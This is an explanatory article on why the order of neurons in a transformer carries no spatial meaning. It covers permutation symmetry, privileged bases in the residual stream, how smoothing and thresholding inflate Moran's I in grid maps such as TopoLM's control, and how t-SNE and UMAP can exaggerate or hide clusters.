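# Spatial layouts of neurons in transformers, which have no spatial structure

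## Why the order of neurons in a transformer carries no information

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and turns each item into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists step by step and uses the final versions to make a prediction. Nearly all large language models are transformers.

Researchers call each entry of such a list a unit, or neuron. To see what a trained model's units do, they often draw them as squares on a grid, colored by how strongly each responds to some kind of text, or as points on a map computed from the units' behavior. The drawings show patches, islands and lobes, much as a brain scan does, but a standard transformer gives its units no location. Whoever made the picture chose the rule for placing the units, and how strongly a patch counts as evidence depends on that rule.

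### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the network's main communication channel.

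A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them short vectors. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, uses the scores to form a weighted average of their values, and multiplies that average by an output matrix. The MLP is a two-layer network that handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W₁, applies a fixed function f to each resulting number individually, and multiplies by another matrix W₂. The outputs of f are the activations of the hidden units, which most people call the transformer's neurons. Between the parts, normalization steps rescale the stream.

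### Permutation symmetry

Leaving out constant terms, the MLP computes W₂ f(W₁x). Row 5 of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit 5, and column 5 of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by P shuffles its entries. Then

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x).

The proof uses the fact that f(Pz) = P f(z) for any activation function f that acts on each coordinate separately, as *Flat oceans* (2026) states. In other words, shuffling the numbers before applying f gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. The right-hand side therefore equals W₂PᵀP f(W₁x), and PᵀP is the identity because Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a shorter proof. The layer's output is a sum with one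 term per hidden unit, and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who published it in 1990.

Here is a case with three hidden units, one output and the input x = (2, 1). The function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
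|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The output is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. If we store the units in the order C, A, B, the activations become (0, 1, 2), the outgoing weights become (5, 3, −1), and the output is still 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. Reordering the units leaves the output unchanged for any other input too. The outgoing weights must move with their units, because with the old weights (3, −1, 5) and the new activations, the output would be 9.

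Three units have six possible orders. A layer of 784 units has 784!, or about 10¹⁹³⁰, and computes the same function in every one. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) used 784 units because they fill a 28 by 28 square. The units in each MLP can be reordered independently of those in other MLPs. Many current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the outputs of two incoming matrices together, so the same reordering has to apply to both matrices.

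Zhao and colleagues report that if two simple networks with tanh activations compute the same function, then under known conditions their weights are the same up to reordering units and flipping signs. The weights of ReLU networks can also differ in scale, since one can scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down without changing the function.

### Whether training could put the units in order anyway

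The symmetry leaves a loophole. All the orders are equivalent, but training might still tend to end in orders where neighbors resemble each other.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) argues that training puts no information in the order of hidden units. Standard initialization draws every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and the usual training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, apply the same update rule to every unit. Shuffling the units before training, and changing nothing else, therefore produces the same network with its units shuffled in the same way. This makes every order of the finished network's units equally likely. The order could carry information only if some part of training used a unit's index, for example to set its learning rate. With dropout, which switches off random units during training,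 the exact argument fails for any fixed set of random choices but still holds on average over them.

They also compared pairs of models, matching each hidden unit in one to the most similar unit in the other and checking whether matched units had similar index numbers. Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, the order of matched units in independently trained pairs looked randomly shuffled. The same was true of two models they trained on the same data with the same recipe but different random starts and data order. In fine-tuned models, however, units kept their positions from the parent model, with p-values too small for the computer to represent, even for a model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens.

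So the index carries some information, as evidence of ancestry, but it gives no reason to think that unit 17 is related to unit 18.

### Why units can change places but cannot mix

Unlike a shuffle, a rotation replaces each coordinate of a vector with a mixture of several, and the nonlinearity can keep a reverse rotation from undoing this. In the three-unit example, a quarter turn of the pair A, B changes their weighted sums from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), and the outgoing weights get the reverse turn. Without the ReLU, the two turns would cancel and the output would stay at −4. With the ReLU, the −2 becomes zero and the output changes from 1 to 3.

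A hidden unit in an MLP therefore has its own weights, and only its place in the list is arbitrary. Researchers call this a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network makes directions along the coordinate axes different from directions chosen at random.

In attention, by contrast, there is no elementwise function between a head's query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*. In the basic architecture, one can therefore rotate one matrix of a pair and undo the rotation in the other, so both the axes inside the head and their order are arbitrary.

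### The residual stream and its privileged basis

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reason that one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the model's matrices to match, because every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. Unlike a rotation inside an attention head, this one has to be global, and *ARO* (2026) spells out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share it. *GradMetaNet* (2025) likewise explains that all layers must share one permutation because they add their results to the same stream.

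The output of an attention or MLP layer has the same coordinates as the residual stream, so coordinate 17 after layer 3 and coordinate 17 after layer 4 are the same coordinate. In a picture of a whole model, a grid square that lights up in layer after layer can therefore reflect real continuity, but that is no reason to expect the squares next to it to light up.

Normalization limits this freedom. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, finds that with generic gains one may still reorder the coordinates of the stream and flip the sign of any of them. Full rotation is possible only after one folds the gains into the neighboring matrices. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which leaves only reordering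 and flipping all the signs at once. Sweeney applied random permitted relabelings to seven models, including a vision transformer, and the raw output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by more than 100. In Sweeney's view, the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed until one has fixed a choice of coordinates.

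In practice, though, the stream does have special axes. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the model stored its information along random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

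Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when the normalization had no per-coordinate gains. Numerical precision was also ruled out, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. A model trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers learned as well as the original, but its outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers did their computing, and not in the stream itself. The remaining candidate was the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update by that weight's past gradients and so depends on the choice of axes, but they did not firmly conclude that it was the cause.

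Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model of 12 million parameters with Adam and with SGD. With Adam, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100. With SGD, it stayed near zero at the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach. Adam therefore seems to be the cause of the high kurtosis in that small model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also identifies Adam as a cause, and says that normalization gains tie a model to particular axes too.

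None of this gives the stream's coordinates an order. Adam favors axes over other directions, but it treats all axes alike. An outlier at coordinate 138 could just as well have appeared at coordinate 600. The *Primer* cites work in which removing the outliers clearly hurt performance, but on a square drawing each would be one bright dot at a random position.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained with different random seeds. The rotation that best matched one copy's stream to another's was as far from "no rotation" as a random rotation, to within 0.1%. A random shuffle of 512 coordinates is almost equally far from "no rotation", so we can't use this distance alone to distinguish a random rotation from a random shuffle. In either case, coordinate 17 of one training run has no special relationship to coordinate 17 of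 the next.

### The order that is real

Some things in a transformer do come in an order, or in fixed groups, and a drawing may show them legitimately.

The order of the layers does carry information, because layer 5 works on what layers 1 to 4 have added to the residual stream. Swapping layers therefore changes the function the model computes. The order of the tokens also carries information, since the model receives it as part of its input.

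The grouping of coordinates into heads is real too. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so the order of the heads is irrelevant. But one cannot move a coordinate from one head to another. Software normally stores the coordinates of a head side by side, so a grid filled row by row from the joined outputs of all heads can show bands that correspond to heads. A reader should rule out this explanation before calling a band a region.

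Many models add finer structure within the heads through rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, each pair by an angle that depends on that position. A head's values can still be rotated freely, but *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that its queries and keys can be rotated only within those fixed pairs, with a separate angle for each pair.

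The case most likely to mislead is the vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so a unit's activations can be arranged on the grid of patches to form a picture with real spatial meaning. The picture shows where in the image the unit responds, but it doesn't give the unit itself a location. Even a patch's activations may not describe only that patch. The *Primer* describes vision transformers in which patches of plain background carry unusually large activations that hold information about the whole image.

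### Position in the cortex

In the brain, two neurons that exchange signals need a fiber between them, and the fiber takes up room, uses energy and delays the signal. More than a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that neurons are positioned to save on this wiring. *Wiring Economy of Pyramidal Cells in the Juvenile Rat Somatosensory Cortex* summarizes his idea as saving "space, time and matter". *The Wiring Economy Principle* adds that building and running the brain takes a large share of the body's energy. If cells with related functions exchange many signals, placing them side by side saves wiring, and this is a standard explanation for why nearby cells in the cortex so often respond to similar things.

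Budd and Kisvárday (2012) argue in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* that the cortex does not strictly minimize wiring length, but balances it against the time signals take. In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, neighboring cells prefer edges of similar orientation, and the preference shifts gradually across the surface. Mice have the same kinds of cells, but those with different preferences are mixed together. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space* discusses how a continuous map would reduce the wiring needed for similar cells to interact.

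Each hidden unit of an MLP in a standard transformer has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream. Multiplying a coordinate by its weight takes the same amount of computation whether the indices of the unit and the coordinate are 1 and 2 or 1 and 700, so nothing rewards the network for keeping related units together.

### Where a layout comes from

A layout is a rule that gives each unit a position in the plane, and such rules have three sources.

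The simplest layout is index order, which fills the square row by row with the 784 numbers in the order the software stores them. For an ordinary model, this amounts to placing the units at random, apart from the head structure described above, so a smooth region in the drawing would need an explanation.

A post-hoc layout starts from something measured on the trained network, usually the units' responses, and computes positions that bring similar units together. Deb, Deb and Murty (2024) stress in *TopoNets* that this doesn't change the underlying representations. Neighbors in the layout are alike because the method put similar units side by side. One has to check the original data to find out how much of the grouping existed beforehand.

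Finally, the layout can be part of training, as in the language models Topoformer (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) and TopoLM. Training then depends on each neuron's index, so the symmetry argument no longer applies, and training can make neighboring neurons similar.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Many recent maps show features instead of units. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector h from one site in the model, computes a much longer list of numbers a = ReLU(W_e h + b), and approximates h as a weighted sum of stored directions, W_d a. Training penalizes reconstruction error and the total size of a, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. The columns of W_d form the dictionary, and a feature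 is one column together with the inputs that activate it. McCann, for instance, trained dictionaries 8 and 32 times as large as the vectors they rebuilt.

An SAE has the same form as an MLP, with an elementwise function between two matrices, so the same proof shows that the order of its features is arbitrary. Features have angles between them in the original space, and a map of features usually starts from those angles, but the mapping method assigns the positions in the plane.

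### What it means for two units to be related

Calling neighbors on a map "functionally related" can mean that they respond to the same inputs, have similar weights, or act together on the output. Theus and colleagues faced a similar choice when they paired the units of two transformers. They could compare activations on shared data, compare weights, or search for the pairing that gave the lowest loss on the task.

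These can differ even in tiny networks. Units A and C in the example above have opposite incoming weights and are never active at the same time, so a map based on responses or on incoming weights would put them far apart. Yet together they compute the distance between the two inputs, A when the first input is larger and C when the second is. Conversely, two units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 4 and −4 have identical responses, but removing both changes nothing because their contributions always cancel.

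Joint effect is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires intervening on the model, either by ablation, which switches units off, or by activation patching, which replaces their activations with those from another input. Estimating the effects from gradients takes much less computation but can be very inaccurate. McCann compared one common estimate, attribution patching, with the measured effect of ablating each of the six layers in a Pythia-70m model. The estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects, compared with 0.98 for a slower method that follows the gradient along the whole path from the replacement activation to the original one.

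## An ordinary language model drawn on a square grid

Rathi and colleagues trained an ordinary language model as the control for TopoLM. Both models follow the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers of 16 attention heads each, and both learned to predict the next token from 10 billion tokens of web text. TopoLM's training also includes a penalty when units close together on a grid behave differently. For the control, they set the weight of this penalty to zero and kept the other settings the same, so the units' positions had no effect on training.

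Each layer has two 28 by 28 grids, one for the 784 numbers that attention adds to the residual stream and one for the 784 that the MLP adds. The units are therefore output coordinates, not the MLP's hidden units. Rathi and colleagues assigned these coordinates to squares at random, with a different assignment for each grid.

To color the squares, they fed the model 288 pairs of verbs and 288 pairs of nouns from a brain-imaging experiment. For each unit they computed a t-value, the difference between its average activations on verbs and on nouns divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Units with higher average activation on verbs are red, and units with higher average activation on nouns are blue. In the control's last MLP layer the colors look scattered, and the paper describes the map as having no clustering.

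### Moran's I

Looking is a poor way to settle this, so Rathi and colleagues also computed Moran's I, a statistic that geographers use to measure how alike neighboring values on a map are:

I = (N / S) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of squares, xᵢ is the value in square i, and x̄ is the mean of the values. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if squares i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of the weights. Neighbors on the same side of the mean add to the total, and neighbors on opposite sides subtract from it. Rathi and colleagues count all eight surrounding squares as neighbors.

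A 4 by 4 map with +1 in the two left columns and −1 in the two right columns has a mean of 0, so I is the number of neighboring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The map has 42 pairs (12 horizontal, 12 vertical and 18 diagonal), and only the 10 that cross the middle disagree, so I = (32 − 10)/42 = 0.52. If the same values are rearranged as a checkerboard, all 24 horizontal and vertical pairs disagree and all 18 diagonal pairs agree, so I = (18 − 24)/42 = −0.14.

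The score depends a lot on which cells count as neighbors. If we leave out the diagonals, the divided map scores 0.67 and the checkerboard scores −1. Values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same rule.

Placing N units at random gives an average Moran's I of −1/(N − 1), slightly below zero, whatever their values are. *Global Spatial Autocorrelation with Moran's I*, a tutorial for the mapping library PySAL, explains that this is because the deviations from the mean must add up to zero. If one square is above the mean, the others are on average slightly below it. For 784 units, the average is −1/783, or about −0.001.

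### The control's unexplained 0.11

The control's verb-noun maps had a Moran's I of 0.11. Rathi and colleagues call this low clustering, which is fair compared with TopoLM's 0.48. A second set of words, with 40 in each of four categories, gave 0.11 for concrete verbs against concrete nouns and 0.12 for abstract verbs against abstract nouns.

But 0.11 is too high to be chance. For normally distributed values on a grid of this size with eight neighbors, PySAL's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a single map that scored 0.11 would be six standard deviations above the average for random placement. A few extreme units wouldn't explain the score, because heavier tails make chance scores vary slightly less on this grid.

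The paper and its appendices give no reason for the excess. The README for Rathi and colleagues' published code lists the libraries that compute Moran's I but does not explain the value. The statistic alone can't identify the cause. The textbook site r-spatial warns that such measures also pick up other errors in modeling the data.

Other ordinary networks don't show the same excess. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, trained small image classifiers with a layer of 121 units arranged on an 11 by 11 grid. In the ten control networks for each dataset, the average Moran's I was about zero, as they expected. However, they calculated it from activations for single images, not from a contrast between two categories. Binhuraib and colleagues trained a control for Topoformer, a version of the language model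 BERT with one attention head per layer. They compared the correlations between pairs of units with the distances between them, and found no discernible organization.

Until someone explains the 0.11, it makes sense to treat it as the baseline for this analysis and compare TopoLM's 0.48 with 0.11 rather than with zero.

A model with a low score can also have specialized units. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, compared a model trained to have a layout with a version trained without the spatial penalty. Units selected for their preferences, such as faces over objects, matched the response profiles of human brain regions about equally well in both models. Moran's I depends on where such units are on the grid, which is arbitrary in an ordinary model.

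### What smoothing does to noise

The brain data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Each measurement point, or voxel, combines the responses of a great many neurons. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues replaced each unit's activation with a weighted average of its own activation and those around it before comparing verbs with nouns. The weights follow a bell curve with a full width at half maximum of 2 squares, so they fall to half at a distance of 1 square. The unit itself has weight 1, each side neighbor 1/2, each diagonal neighbor 1/4, and a unit two squares away in a straight line 1/16. The weights add up to about 4.5, so a unit's own activation gets only 22% of the weight in its smoothed value.

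After smoothing, the control's Moran's I was 0.60, which would usually be read as strong clustering. Rathi and colleagues point out that TopoLM scored higher, at 0.81, but they don't calculate what pure noise would score after the same smoothing.

That calculation is short. Assume that the units are independent and vary equally, and ignore the edges of the grid. Two smoothed values are then correlated only because their averages share some of the same units. At distance r the weight is 2^(−r²). Multiplying two such sets of weights, centered d squares apart, and adding up the products gives a correlation of

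2^(−d²/2).

The correlation is 0.71 for the four side neighbors (d = 1) and 0.50 for the four diagonal neighbors (d² = 2), so the mean over all eight is 0.60. On a map of this size, Moran's I is close to the average correlation between neighbors, so random noise should score about 0.60, which is the value reported for the control.

This formula treats the grid as continuous, but adding up the weights square by square gives 0.705 and 0.497, and the mean is still 0.60. The result depends heavily on the smoothing width. With a width of 3 squares instead of 2, noise would score about 0.79, almost as high as TopoLM at a width of 2.

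We can also use the smoothed score to check the raw one. If neighboring units in the control really had verb-noun preferences correlated at 0.11, with no correlation beyond the eight neighbors, smoothing would raise the map's score to about 0.65 under the same assumptions. The reported 0.60 is closer to what we would expect if neighbors were unrelated. This is weak evidence, since real units are neither independent nor equally variable, but it suggests that the raw 0.11 has some cause other than related units lying side by side.

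The t-value of a single unit doesn't depend on how large its activations are, because a larger difference comes with a proportionally larger uncertainty. But Rathi and colleagues smoothed the activations before computing t-values, so units with larger activations count for more. If one unit's activations are 20 times larger than its neighbors', as with the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied in the residual stream, it counts 10 times as much as the square's own unit in the average for an adjacent square, and 5 times as much in a diagonal square. All nine squares then show roughly the preference of that one unit, so the map has a solid patch where it would otherwise have a single dot.

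### How the drawing itself can add regions

Plotting software can produce an effect similar to smoothing by blending the colors between the centers of neighboring squares, which turns isolated dots into soft blobs. A paper's methods section describes smoothing but may not mention this blending. Blending doesn't affect the measurements as long as one computes Moran's I from the units rather than from the pixels of the finished image. Using pixels inflates the score even without blending. If each unit fills a block of 2 by 2 pixels, three of every pixel's eight neighbors belong to the same unit, so pure noise scores about 0.375.

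Many maps also leave out units whose preference is not statistically significant. Rathi and colleagues computed Moran's I on complete maps, and they warn that thresholding first would artificially inflate it by creating continuous patches of zeros. This can happen when a map has a genuine patch surrounded by faint noise, because setting the noise to zero removes the mismatches between neighbors there. But thresholding alone cannot create clustering among randomly placed units, because their Moran's I averages −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of units, whatever their values are, even if most are zero.

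The published maps for the second set of words show only the significant units, while the scores describe all units.

Thresholds matter more when a researcher also counts connected regions. To find clusters of units that prefer sentences to strings of nonwords, Rathi and colleagues started from the most selective unit and kept adding the most selective neighbor until no neighbor passed the significance test. They discarded clusters of fewer than 10 units. How strict this minimum is depends on how many units pass. If half the squares of a large grid pass, at random positions, most of them connect into one region through shared sides and corners. A researcher therefore needs to compare the number and size of clusters with random placement too.

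People also see patches where there are none. If we color each square of a 28 by 28 grid by tossing a fair coin, the grid will contain on average about 91 single-color 2 by 2 blocks, counting overlapping ones, and two or three single-color 3 by 3 blocks. An ordinary transformer drawn on a grid has no real regions, but readers used to maps of rainfall or house prices have good reason to expect them. *Spatial Autocorrelation*, a textbook chapter on geographic data, remarks that it is hard to find mapped features without some non-random pattern, because places close together tend to be alike.

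If the coordinates are drawn in index order, the attention heads can produce bands that could be mistaken for regions. Each of the control's 16 heads has 49 coordinates, which would fill one and three-quarter rows of the grid. A head that responds more strongly to the difference between verbs and nouns would appear as a band of deep color, probably a mix of red and blue. Rathi and colleagues avoided this by taking the outputs after the output matrix had mixed the heads and by assigning coordinates to squares at random.

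Changing the width of the grid exposes such a band. In a grid 49 squares wide, each head fills exactly one row. The width also determines which units are vertical neighbors. Unit 30 lies below unit 2 in a grid 28 squares wide, but below unit 3 in a grid 27 squares wide. If a region changes shape when the width changes, it comes from the numbering of the units.

### Shuffling the positions

To fix nearly all of these problems, one can give the units new random positions, repeat the whole analysis, and check how often the result looks as clustered as the original. An ordinary model's units have no positions of their own, so the shuffled layouts are as legitimate as the first one. This test can reuse the recorded activations and doesn't require retraining the model.

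PySAL gives the standard version of the test. It computes Moran's I for the observed map, then recomputes it after each of many shuffles of the values, usually 999 or 9,999. If C of the M shuffled maps score at least as high as the observed map, the p-value is (C + 1)/(M + 1), so 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001. In the tutorial's example, rental prices in Berlin neighborhoods have a Moran's I of 0.66, and none of the 999 shuffled maps scores that high.

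To test a smoothed map against chance, we need to shuffle the units before smoothing. If we shuffle the finished values of the control's smoothed map instead, we destroy the similarity that smoothing created. The shuffled maps then score around −0.001, and the observed 0.60 appears to be more than 30 standard deviations above chance. If we shuffle the units first and then smooth, compute the t-values and score the map, the comparison maps should also score around 0.60, and the control no longer stands out. Thresholding and cluster searches should also come after the shuffle.

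The control for TopoLM was trained separately but went through the same smoothing, so comparing 0.81 with 0.60 already accounts for most of the smoothing's effect. But the two models learned different weights, and their units may differ in ways unrelated to position, such as how many are selective or how unequal their activations are. Shuffling TopoLM's own units would change their positions without changing their responses.

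Other measures of clustering also need a comparison value. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports the average distance, on a 16 by 24 grid, between the 16 units that respond most to a given class of image, along with the distance expected for 16 random squares, 10.618. Without the second number, a reader could hardly judge whether an average of 10 is close together or far apart. Truong and Hasson assigned the units of their control networks to the grid at random and measured the distance between units with similar responses. On images of handwritten digits, at one level of similarity, this distance was 5.58 squares. The networks they trained to make neighboring units respond alike scored at most 5.57, so the training had almost no effect on this measure.

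Bands that come from attention heads will pass a full-shuffle test, because the shuffle breaks up the heads along with everything else. To check for regions beyond the heads, one can shuffle each head's coordinates only among that head's own squares. If the shuffled maps score as high as the original, the grouping into heads is enough to explain the pattern.

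## How t-SNE and UMAP can show clusters that the data barely contain

A grid filled in index order ignores what the units do, but two popular projection methods, t-SNE and UMAP, use that information. They take a vector for each unit, feature or input and place it as a point in the plane so that near neighbors stay near. Researchers saw the "lobes" of SAE features and the "body plan" of a small language model in maps of this kind. Both methods put similar items side by side by design, so the gaps between clusters most need explaining.

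Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can draw clear gaps between groups that are barely separated in the data. They took 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers computed from its gene activity, and built an "impostor" dataset of the same size in which all points are nearly the same distance apart. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are very hard to tell apart, and both show well-separated clusters.

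### How t-SNE places points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) in 2008. The algorithm begins by converting distances into affinities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, then point i's affinity for point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points other than i, so each point's affinities add up to 1. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. Users set it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly a point's effective number of neighbors, and the algorithm finds the bandwidth that gives each point this perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the point's affinities in bits, so a point with equal affinity for 30 others and none for the rest has a perplexity of 30. Because all points have the same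 perplexity, those in sparse regions get larger bandwidths than those in dense regions. The algorithm then averages the affinities in the two directions between each pair of points and divides by the number of points n, so that pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Next, t-SNE gives each point a position in the plane and computes affinities between positions. If rᵢⱼ is the distance on the map, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹

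This curve, a Student's t-distribution, has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. The older method SNE used a bell curve on the map too, which made its clusters crowd together, as Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*. A pair's weight falls to 1% of its value at distance zero when the two points are 2.1 units apart in SNE, but almost 10 units apart in t-SNE. The choice of curve therefore creates some of the white space in a t-SNE plot.

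The algorithm then moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair that is close in the data but far apart on the map adds a lot to this sum, while a pair that is far apart in the data adds very little wherever its points end up, because its pᵢⱼ is near zero. Each step pulls a pair together if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and pushes it apart if pᵢⱼ is smaller. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) describes a common addition called early exaggeration, which multiplies the pull by a constant, usually 12, during the first steps. The search normally ends in a local minimum, so the result depends on where the points start.

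### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, begins by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbors. It subtracts the distance to the closest neighbor from the other distances and converts the results to weights between 0 and 1.

As Islam and Fleischer (2025) point out in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, UMAP doesn't normalize these weights over all pairs, either in the data or on the map. Its map affinity is 1/(1 + a·r²ᵇ), with default values of a = 1.58 and b = 0.89, which is close to t-SNE's curve before normalization. The loss treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question:

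−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Computing this for every pair would be slow, so UMAP pulls linked pairs together one at a time and, for each pair, pushes away several randomly chosen points.

UMAP also lowers its learning rate to zero during the run, which is part of the reason its clusters look sharp. When Islam and Fleischer kept the rate constant while mapping handwritten digits, neighbors ended up about three times as far apart relative to the size of the map.

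### Why adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged

Suppose we add the same number C to every squared distance in the data. Since

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²),

the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator gain the same factor, which cancels. This is true for any bandwidth, so the perplexity at each bandwidth stays the same and the algorithm picks the same bandwidths as before. The loss function is then identical, and from the same starting positions t-SNE draws the same map.

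A dataset with these larger distances always exists. We can construct one by giving every point its own new axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on two of the new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues mainly use the silhouette score to measure how separate clusters are. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, and a score of 0 means no separation.

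If any two points in a dataset are 1 apart when they belong to the same one of two clusters and 3 apart when they don't, adding 100 to every squared distance changes those distances to about 10.05 and 10.44.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within clusters | 1 | √101 ≈ 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | √109 ≈ 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Between-cluster affinity as a share of within-cluster affinity, for σ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

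In the original data, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. After the change, points in different clusters are only 4% farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE still computes the same affinities.

Bergam and colleagues made their impostor in the same way. They shrank all the squared distances between cells until the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to each, and used a standard method to find points with those distances. Shrinking the distances doesn't affect t-SNE either, because its bandwidths shrink in proportion.

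### Two theorems on what a plot can reveal

Bergam and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that, for any dataset divided into clusters, one can construct an impostor with the same number of points whose silhouette score is any chosen fraction of the original's, such as a thousandth. At every perplexity, t-SNE can settle on exactly the same layouts for both datasets. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 could therefore come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They prove similar results for two other measures of clustering.

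Theorem 5 covers the reverse case, in which almost identical data give different plots. For any two arrangements that t-SNE can produce with a given number of points, there are two datasets, one for each arrangement, whose squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes. The paper demonstrates this with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. After changes of at most 1% to the squared distances, t-SNE drew very different pictures depending on the changes.

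This is less alarming than it sounds, because when all distances are nearly equal, the small differences between them are the only information in the data, and the 1% changes replaced that information completely. The changes were also designed to produce particular pictures. But the case still matters in practice, because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

Before running t-SNE, analysts often reduce data to a few dozen dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. After this step, the invariance is no longer exact. Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores in tests on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 100 dimensions.

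They tested UMAP only by experiment. It drew the impostor with much the same clusters as the real cells, though in different places, and it was very unstable on nearly equidistant points. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbor, which helps to explain why the clusters were similar. For large C, √(d² + C) is approximately √C + d²/(2√C), so the subtraction removes the large common part √C. The remainder depends on d² instead of d, so the weights change somewhat but the neighbors stay the same.

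### How one added point can hide the clusters

A plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the mean of the data, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

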